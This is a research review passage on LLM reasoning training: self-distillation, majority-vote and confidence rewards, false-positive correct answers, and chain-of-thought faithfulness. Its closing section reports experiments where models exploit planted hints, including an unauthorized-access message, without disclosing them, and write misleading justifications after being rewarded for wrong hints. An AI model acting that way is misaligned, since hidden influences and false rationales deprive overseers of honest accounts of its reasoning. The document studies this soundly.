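The divergence is 0.37, and reducing it makes "14" more likely. If the student goes on to write "12", GRPO gives the whole attempt one low score, which also discourages the correct derivative before it. OPSD can approve of the derivative and correct only the last token. It also needs just one attempt per problem, and a failed attempt still produces a signal. (STaR's hints instead produce new traces to imitate.)

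Zhao, Xie and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and tested them on three sets of competition problems. OPSD's best checkpoints beat GRPO's by 5.7 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and by less than one point at 4 and 8 billion. OPSD sampled one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. After a fixed 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 0.2 points higher than before training.

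The later dispute centred on how the set-up used Qwen3's thinking mode, which makes the model write a long block of reasoning before its response. The best results came from a teacher with this mode on and a student with it off, so the teacher had two advantages over the student, the solution and the thinking mode.

### Gains that stay with the training problems

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in the same month, gives the teacher different material: one of the model's own successful attempts at the problem, plus any error messages from running its code. They reported a 7.6% improvement over GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, noticed that this experiment trained and tested on the same problems and held back only half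 of each problem's test cases. They split the problems into two halves, trained on one for 200 steps and tested on the other:

| Change on unseen problems, in points | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO gained between 16.7 and 18.4 points on unseen test cases for the problems it had trained on, so it had overfitted to those problems rather than to the test cases used in training.

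Something similar happened outside programming. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of five subjects, four sciences and the use of software tools. SDPO and GRPO both raised average accuracy on the trained subject from about 50% to about 66%. But training on any of the sciences with SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by about one point. Training on tool use slightly raised accuracy on the other subjects with SDPO and slightly lowered it with GRPO.

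A theoretical argument had suggested that self-distillation should behave like reinforcement learning. Imagine an ideal teacher π\*, whose distribution over whole attempts is the student's own with the right answers made more likely:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets how strongly the teacher favours right answers, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The log of the ratio π_θ/π\* is then log *Z* − *R*/β. The constant log *Z* averages out of the gradient, which leaves

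$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$$

Moving towards such a teacher is the same as increasing the expected reward. A real teacher is just a model with a solution in its prompt, so Adhinarta and colleagues measured how closely it resembles the ideal one. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's update with the reward gradient on held-out problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, GRPO with thinking off scored +0.118, and six variants of OPSD scored between −0.172 and −0.157. All 24 variants across four sizes of Qwen3 had negative scores. On Olmo, the scores were too close to zero to interpret.

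A negative score means that a very small training step should lower the reward on new problems. But some of the same OPSD variants greatly raised accuracy over a full training run. The measurement is therefore good evidence that OPSD doesn't work by approximating reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that it can't help.

### Does the worked solution matter?

To separate the teacher's two advantages, Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the student's thinking mode off and varied what the teacher saw and whether its thinking mode was on. They then tested the students with thinking off, where the untrained model averaged 19.3%:

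| What the teacher saw | Teacher thinking on | Teacher thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The gain came from the thinking mode, and the right solution helped no more than an irrelevant one. The students had learned to write long reasoning with the mode off. Students with thinking teachers wrote the marker that closes a thinking block in up to 69.9% of responses, although no block was open. The untrained model already scored 63.1% with thinking on, so these students had recovered part of an ability that the model loses when thinking is off. When Adhinarta and colleagues tested the students with thinking on, all six variants scored within a point of each other, about 1.4 to 2.2 points above the untrained model.

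Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern in a separate audit and called it "reasoning arbitrage". When the teacher had thinking turned on and the students were tested with it off, students whose teacher saw only the problem beat those whose teacher saw the solution by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion.

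Their audit also suggests why the solution gets lost. With the solution, the teacher can often recover from mistakes but usually fails to detect them, which makes it a poor source of token-by-token corrections. On 35 problems that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed twelve times each, the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 0% to 58.6%. When the teacher had to continue a student's attempt from just after an error, the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher with the solution whether a partial attempt was correct so far, it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error, depending on model size. The divergence between teacher and student was also not consistently larger on wrong attempts than on right ones.

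Several results suggest the opposite. Qiu and Agarwal themselves tested a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. After 100 steps, the purified method scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, whereas standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. The purified method's gain must have come from the solution, because teacher and student both had thinking on, and without the solution the teacher would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing.

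Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, replaced the full solution with an outline that gave the starting state, the goal, the constraints and the steps from start to goal. On Qwen3-4B, the outline raised average accuracy from 61.8% to 64.3%. Scrambling the order of the steps removed most of that gain, and an outline from a different problem gave no gain. The full solution gave no gain either, which is consistent with the audits' findings on ordinary OPSD. The study differs from the audits only on whether relevant information can ever help.

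It also measured a side effect that matters to anyone who reads the traces. On held-out problems, 2.2% of the ordinary OPSD model's responses cited a reference solution, answer key or hint that was not in the prompt. With the outline, the rate was 0.4%.

The benefit of self-teaching also depends on the model family and checkpoint. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave teachers six versions of the same solution, from the bare answer to a full trace of about 4,900 tokens, and compared each with a teacher that saw no solution. Tested with thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when its teacher saw no solution and 3.1 when its teacher saw a polished one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing six versions. In SmolLM3-3B, an open model from another family, the full trace added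 2.0 points at step 50, but by step 100 every student they compared was worse than the untrained model. In both families, gains became losses when the student wrote its training attempts with thinking on.

### Wrong solutions and reversed teachers

If an irrelevant solution can work as well as the correct one, an incorrect solution to the right problem might do no harm. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, took solutions from a larger model and sorted them by whether they ended in the right answer. With Qwen3-4B on text problems, correct and incorrect solutions each raised accuracy by 1.95 points. With a related model on mathematics problems that include images, correct solutions raised it by 3.7 points and incorrect ones by 3.0. Supervised fine-tuning on the image problems depended more on correctness,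 gaining 2.1 points from correct solutions and 0.9 from incorrect ones.

The difference comes from how each method uses the text. Fine-tuning trains the student to copy every token of a wrong solution, including the mistake. In OPSD, the solution only affects how the teacher scores the student's own tokens. Most of those tokens come long before any answer, and 69% of the attempts reached the 1,024-token limit without stating one. The incorrect solutions were also probably near misses, because Radevski and colleagues used only problems that the larger model had solved at least once.

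Measurements by Radevski and colleagues help to explain why irrelevant solutions work in some experiments. On text problems, a solution to a different problem produced a signal about half as strong as the matching solution did, in a fairly similar direction (cosine 0.63). On image problems, the signal was about a quarter as strong and its direction was less similar (0.34). The student for the text problems had a thinking mode, which they suspect supplies much of the signal that the two solutions have in common. So the finding that any solution will do may hold only for text problems and models with a thinking mode.

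He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, kept thinking mode off for both teacher and student and still saw large changes. Training directly on the loss above made Qwen3-1.7B imitate a teacher that already knew the solution and had little need to explore. Average responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The published version of OPSD clips the loss, capping how much each vocabulary entry can contribute. With clipping, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, even though the model moved further from its teacher.

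The table of invented probabilities shows how this can happen. The term for "14" is +0.53. If the threshold is below 0.53, the term becomes a constant, and only the other two rows contribute to the gradient. He, Li and colleagues prove that the clipped loss has the same gradient as an unclipped one with a different target. Here that target gives "14" a probability of 0.45, less than the student's 0.50, even though the teacher gives it 0.90.

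They then reversed the teacher on purpose, training the student towards tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the teacher did. Responses grew much longer, and Qwen3-8B reached 73.3%, or 71.5% when the teacher was given another problem's solution. When the reversal was too strong, responses grew until they hit the 32,000-token limit and accuracy fell to zero. All these results come from 30 AIME problems and one training seed, but they fit the view that the teacher mainly controls how long the student reasons.

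This seems to contradict Adhinarta and colleagues, who found almost no gain from a teacher with thinking off. Different clipping thresholds may explain the discrepancy. He, Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0000001, which removes nearly every token the teacher favours, while Qiu and Agarwal, like Zhang, Chow and colleagues, used 0.05. They also trained on attempts of up to 8,192 tokens instead of about 1,000. Nobody has yet varied the threshold, the attempt length and the thinking mode together, and nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen3 on competition mathematics. The best-supported conclusion is that a full solution adds at most a point or two to ordinary OPSD, and that most of the reported large gains come from longer reasoning.

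### Rewarding agreement

All the methods so far start from problems with trusted solutions or checks. When there are none, a developer can let the model vote. It makes many attempts, the program treats the most common final answer as correct, and attempts that reach it get a reward of 1. Another option is to reward confidence. One version, self-certainty, is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

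where *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens at each step.

Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that all such methods make the model favor the answers it already prefers even more strongly, which helps if its confident answers tend to be right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how voting can fail. If a wrong answer wins the vote, training makes the model give it more often, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The majority is wrong much more often on harder problems.

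Voting therefore can't add any information when each problem is considered alone. Yet training on the votes raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this gain by the combined effect of the problems in a batch, which all share the model's parameters. A problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. In an examination of 76 problems on which the vote was wrong, the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

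Errors cancel if they point in unrelated directions. Over *B* problems their sum grows roughly as √*B*, while the useful signal, which has a shared direction, grows as *B*. Random errors are the clearest case. If each reward *r* flips between 0 and 1 with probability ε, its expected value becomes

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1 - r) = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ε and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. At a 30% error rate, the expected step is 40% as large and points the same way. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped the same fraction of labels by a common rule based on length, the update no longer pointed in the correct direction.

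On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, individual updates based on voting pointed in the same average direction as those based on true labels, within measurement error. Over a whole training run, however, true labels still gave better results.

### Collapse

Small shared errors can build up over a long training run. He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewards based on agreement or confidence always improved a model at first and then degraded it. When the decline began depended more on the starting model than on training settings. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when the model initially favored a wrong answer on every problem.

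*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a reason. Its theory and experiments show a sharp threshold in the number of training problems, above which the shared part of the updates reinforces itself. Removing that shared part prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer runs. But a confident model can still be wrong, so avoiding collapse doesn't prove that it is learning anything true.

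A few real labels can help if they go to problems with wrong votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a strategy that tended to label such problems substantially reduced collapse. But that strategy was idealised, and a developer without an answer key has to guess which votes are wrong.

### Why Qwen learned and Llama memorized

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of imperfect supervision in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They then weakened the supervision in three ways: very few training problems, wrong labels, and rewards from voting or self-certainty.

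With few problems, the training reward itself gave the clearest warning. Rahman and colleagues define the saturation step as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
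| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Llama mastered the eight problems fastest but generalized the least from them. None of these runs improved much after saturating. Training the Qwen models on 2,048 problems was hardly better than training them on eight when compared at the same step, whereas Llama generally needed at least 512 problems to generalize well. On graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, Qwen also saturated sooner and depended more on the amount of data, like Llama.

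For the second test, Rahman and colleagues replaced a fraction of the correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. Up to 30% wrong labels did little damage in most settings. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but its performance on graph puzzles got worse once 50% were wrong, as did Llama's performance. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so Llama was fitting wrong answers about as easily as correct ones.

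Replacing the labels entirely was much riskier. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with voting. On science, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its attempts converged on one answer. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not seem to explain its early saturation. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a difference in "reasoning faithfulness", by which they mean that the steps logically support the answer. In this report's terms, that is validity, not faithfulness. An AI judge labelled each trace as aligned with its answer, partially aligned or misaligned. On mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's had reasoning that supported them.

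Validity alone did not predict success in every subject. Nearly all models had high validity scores in science, and Qwen and Llama had similar ones on graph puzzles. The measure that matched the results in all three subjects was the variety among valid traces only. With so few combinations of model and subject, it is hard to separate the effect of this measure from the other differences between the two model families.

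Rahman and colleagues therefore tried to improve the weakest case. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Before fine-tuning, they gave some copies extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All copies then went through reinforcement learning with eight problems, with 70% wrong labels, or with voting.

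Fine-tuning on traces made substantial learning possible in the eight-problem and voting settings, and extra pretraining increased the gains. With 70% wrong labels, fine-tuning on traces brought no meaningful improvement without the extra pretraining. Combining the two worked best in all three settings. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on solutions alone helped only with wrong labels, and only modestly. The models trained on traces also saturated later and had a higher share of valid traces.

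This is stronger evidence than the comparison between families, because the starting model and the problems were the same. But it doesn't show that validity caused the difference, because full traces also contain about four times as many tokens as the solutions, and they teach a model to work at length and perhaps to check itself. Researchers could test the effect of validity by fine-tuning one copy on valid traces and another on equally long traces with broken logic, then giving both the same weak rewards.

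## Does a correct answer show that the reasoning was valid?

STaR and RLVR use a correct answer as a proxy for valid reasoning, because a program can check a number far more easily than an argument. A trace that reaches the correct answer through invalid steps is a false positive. Selecting traces with correct answers raises the share of valid traces, but many false positives remain, and their share grows as problems get harder for the model.

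### How much gets through by chance

Suppose a model reasons validly to the right answer in a share *v* of its attempts. In the rest, its answer is right with probability *g*, whatever the steps say. Among the traces that pass the filter, the share of false positives is

$$\frac{(1-v)\,g}{v + (1-v)\,g}$$

For a blind guess, *g* is 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, 0.2 with five answer options and 0.001 with AIME's thousand possible answers.

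| Share of attempts with valid reasoning | False positives, yes-or-no questions | False positives, five options | False positives, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 0.9% |

Filtering traces by whether they reach the correct answer works worst on the problems the model finds hardest. Sampling more attempts doesn't fix this. If a model can't solve a five-option question and guesses at random 20 times, it has about a 99% chance of producing at least one trace that passes the filter.

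### Right answers that are not lucky guesses

False positives are common in competition mathematics, although by this calculation there should be almost none. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model judge three open models' solutions to problems from a mathematics training set. Between 20% and 40% of the solutions with correct answers contained an invalid step. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. These figures are rough because AI judges make mistakes. Several of the judges they tested flagged trivia such as unsimplified fractions.

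People find the same problem when they read the solutions. In Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, four annotators sorted the false positives of a 4-billion-parameter model after outcome-reward training:

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0 | 34 |
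| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes *x* = 1003 after some confused work, with no justification | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Harmless error | Gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

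A miracle step is a more serious flaw than forgetting to rule out *x* = 0, because it leaves the answer without a supporting argument, while the missing case is only a gap in an otherwise usable one.

Miracle steps probably come partly from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other false positives. A model that already favours the right answer isn't guessing at random, so its *g* on AIME can be far above 0.001. But being among 64 candidates is far from being the model's top answer, and Mang and colleagues call memorization a likely contributor, not the whole explanation.

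Flawed successes, in which a model reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning, seem to help the model early in training and hold it back later. When Ding and colleagues treated them as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher AIME scores. Their method therefore gives a sound success a reward of 1, a flawed success 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a flawed success gets a positive advantage when wrong attempts outnumber sound ones and a negative advantage when sound attempts outnumber wrong ones. For example, if a group of eight has two flawed successes, one sound attempt and five wrong ones, the mean is −0.5 and training encourages the flawed attempts. If the other six are instead four sound attempts and two wrong ones, the mean is +0.25 and training discourages the flawed attempts.

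Correct answers with unsound reasoning also inflate pass@k, so Mang and colleagues computed a stricter version that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is sound too. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the model they rewarded only for correct answers scored 26.7%. A version whose reward also depended on the reasoning scored 62.6% and took 71% fewer miracle steps.

Stronger models also produced false positives. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which every right answer from their small model was a false positive, and gave them to the leading models of 2025. Annotators found false positives in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

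*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of olympiad problems that gave even worse figures. Only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. Models have improved greatly since. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where judges mark the written argument as well as the answer. But those medals don't establish how often a model reasons validly when only its answer counts.

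### Word problems that a program can check

Judging prose always involves some interpretation. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this by using iGSM, whose generator records exactly which quantities each problem requires. One of their examples, reworded here, states four facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
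- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts.

| Quantity | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | A stated number | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | Ilea per manatee | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | Manatees per marsh | 21 |
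| Organs per manatee | Glands and ilea per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
| Organs per marsh | Manatees per marsh, organs per manatee | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

The middle column describes the problem's dependency graph in words. Each quantity has an arrow coming from every quantity needed to compute it. No arrow leads from the walruses towards the question, so a solution can leave them out. The last two quantities are not in the problem text, so the model has to work out that it needs them.

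The program runs four checks on a trace. Every quantity must be defined before a step uses it, every step must use exactly the inputs in the graph, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the quantity in the question. Suppose a trace computes organs per manatee by adding *manatees per marsh*, instead of salivary glands, to ilea. The sum is still 21 + 18, but the trace fails the second check.

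Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and an architecture like that of GPT-2. The training problems needed up to 15 operations (the manatee problem needs five), and the test problems needed up to 23. The "clean" model saw only valid traces without unnecessary steps. It answered 100.0% of familiar problems correctly, but its performance declined on longer ones:

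| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces of these that pass the syntax and arithmetic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column shows that, on the hardest problems, about half of the false positives are well formed and contain no wrong sums. A reader would notice the mistakes in these traces only by comparing each step with the problem.

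Most of these traces reached the correct answer by luck. On the hardest problems, 377 false positives contained a well-formed step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the answer was still correct because the wrong quantity or result had the same value as the right one. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end, but the answer was still correct.

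Zeros are unusually common in iGSM, so the 31.6% wouldn't carry over to ordinary problems. Some traces also failed because of slips that a human marker would forgive. One used a capital *U* after defining only a lowercase *u*. The downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure. Three training runs scored between 47.3% and 58.5% on the hardest problems, but in each run 68% to 71% of the correct answers had valid traces.

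By the same counts, 42% of all the clean model's traces on the hardest problems were valid. Keeping only those with correct answers would raise that share to 68%, because it would remove about two thirds of the invalid traces and only 6% of the valid ones. Nearly a third of the traces in the filtered training set would still be invalid.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces but left the answers correct. They trained one model on "swapped" traces, each taken from an unrelated problem. They trained others on partly shuffled traces, and one on answers alone.

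| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model never wrote a valid trace. Given a problem about the bones of a shark, it wrote three steps about canned broth and then gave the right answer. It got about 82% of familiar problems right, but the model with no trace did better (bottom row). Most familiar problems are short enough for the network to solve without written steps. The swapped model's accuracy fell from 100% at four operations to 30% at eleven. Beyond the training range, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

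A correct answer to an easy problem is very weak evidence that the trace is valid, because the model may not have needed a trace. On harder problems, a useful trace makes a large difference, but it still doesn't have to be valid.

The shuffled traces show that a correct answer doesn't mean the reasoning was valid. To make the "10% shuffled" traces, a program replaces the first 10% of each trace's sentences, rounded to whole sentences, with one block of the same tokens in random order and leaves the rest intact. Because of the rounding, this scrambles 21% of the tokens on average. A model trained on these traces learns to write a scrambled block followed by normal sentences, so every trace it writes fails the check at the start. Its accuracy still matches the clean model's at every level.

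With 30% shuffled, accuracy drops, but the model still answers 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without a trace. In one of its traces, the readable sentences after a block of gibberish use the values 13 and 22 for two quantities that no readable sentence has defined. Both values are correct and appear in the block, which suggests that the model can still use values from the gibberish. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats a trace as stored state, which carries intermediate results from one run of the network to the next. On this view, a later run needs to be able to retrieve the number 13, but the text around it doesn't have to make sense in English.

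### Tidy traces as evidence of planning

In earlier work on iGSM, Ye and colleagues trained models on traces that left out irrelevant quantities, such as the walruses. The models' own traces also left them out, which Ye and colleagues took as a sign that the models planned which steps they needed. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the clean model.

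They also kept the problem text and changed the question so that the calculations could stop earlier than usual. Among correctly answered 20-operation problems, the share whose traces contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the unnecessary steps were part of the solution to the original question. This is good evidence that habits from training shape the traces. It doesn't rule out planning, since more than 90% of the traces for the new questions still contained no unnecessary steps.

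### Mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a different problem, finding a path through a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The two studies share authors, so they aren't fully independent. The training traces record the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore, each with its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, closes it and adds its neighbours to the list. A program can replay such a trace and reject it if, for example, it enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the list. The path at the end also has to match the one the search found.

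The models had about 380 million parameters and trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each row below shows models tested on the type of maze they trained on:

| Training traces | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% solved, 97.7% of these with valid traces | 56.2% solved, 81.1% of these with valid traces |
| Swapped between mazes | 83.3% solved, none with valid traces | 89.1% solved, none with valid traces |

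A model trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of them, so swapped traces helped a lot here, whereas on iGSM they did slightly worse than no traces. In a second run, with randomly placed walls, swapped traces again did better than correct ones (86.8% against 64.9%). Perhaps the extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, as rows of dots do on some tasks. A long word problem has to be solved step by step, and an unrelated trace can't store the intermediate results.

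Validity again declined with difficulty in a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes. When the search was of a length seen in training, 87.9% of the model's correct paths had valid traces. When it was much longer than any in training, the model solved 16.2% of the mazes, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues then applied GRPO with a reward for correct paths, the closest their study comes to self-training with an answer filter. On mazes with random walls, this raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Out of every 100 mazes, correct solutions with valid traces fell from about 46 to 39, while those with invalid traces rose from about 11 to 50, so false positives accounted for all of the net gain. The drop in validity isn't inevitable,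 because on loop-free mazes the same training raised accuracy to 89.6% and validity stayed at about 98%.

Small models trained on only one kind of puzzle may also behave differently from large pretrained ones. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search written out in English. After training on correct traces, the model solved 100.0% of new mazes of that type, and every trace it produced was valid. On loop-free mazes from a generator that tends to produce long corridors, it solved 99.3%, compared with 76.6% after training on swapped traces and 78.2% after training on paths alone.

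The researchers consider these results broadly consistent with their main findings, since the model trained on swapped, unrelated traces did far better than the untrained one. But training on paths alone did about as well, so the swapped traces added little or nothing. Correct traces did help this model, and on familiar kinds of maze its correct answers came with valid reasoning. The link was weaker on cave-like mazes, where the model solved 53.4% and only about a third of those solutions had valid traces.

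An invalid trace doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, either. After GRPO, the small model trained on swapped traces solved 99.5% of loop-free mazes, each time after writing a search of a different maze. Its network must have computed the path somehow, but the checker can only show that the written search wasn't a valid way to find it.

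## Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A program can check a written step against the problem, but checking faithfulness requires comparing the trace with the computation inside the network, which nobody can fully describe. Researchers instead introduce a known influence on the answer and see whether the trace mentions it, look for contradictions between answers, alter the trace, or read part of the network's internal activity. They have found that many traces omit something that influenced the answer, and many continue after the answer is settled. These findings don't show that most traces are false. A trace seems to reveal most when the model could not have solved the problem without it.

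### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint pointing to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a reader would expect a faithful trace to mention the hint. In an early version from 2023, according to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin and colleagues compared similar prompts that differed in a biasing feature and found that the feature affected the answers but the traces didn't mention it.

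Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some of their hints were fairly neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that included an answer. One of the more worrying hints was a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, along with an answer it could choose whether to use. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong.

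When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The rate also tended to be lower on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the models rarely mentioned hints because they hardly needed their traces to answer the questions. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome rewards on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting it to rely more on its trace and so reveal more. The rate at which it mentioned hints rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one evaluation and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects)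 and 20% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Outcome rewards do not directly reward a model for mentioning hints.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence that traces can be misleading. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint in under 2% of traces. Many traces instead contained arguments for the wrong answer. In an example from Anthropic, the question is what increases cancer risk, the hint points to fish, and the trace gives a long justification for fish. Those reasons almost certainly didn't produce the answer, so the trace is misleading in a way that omitting the hint alone might not be.

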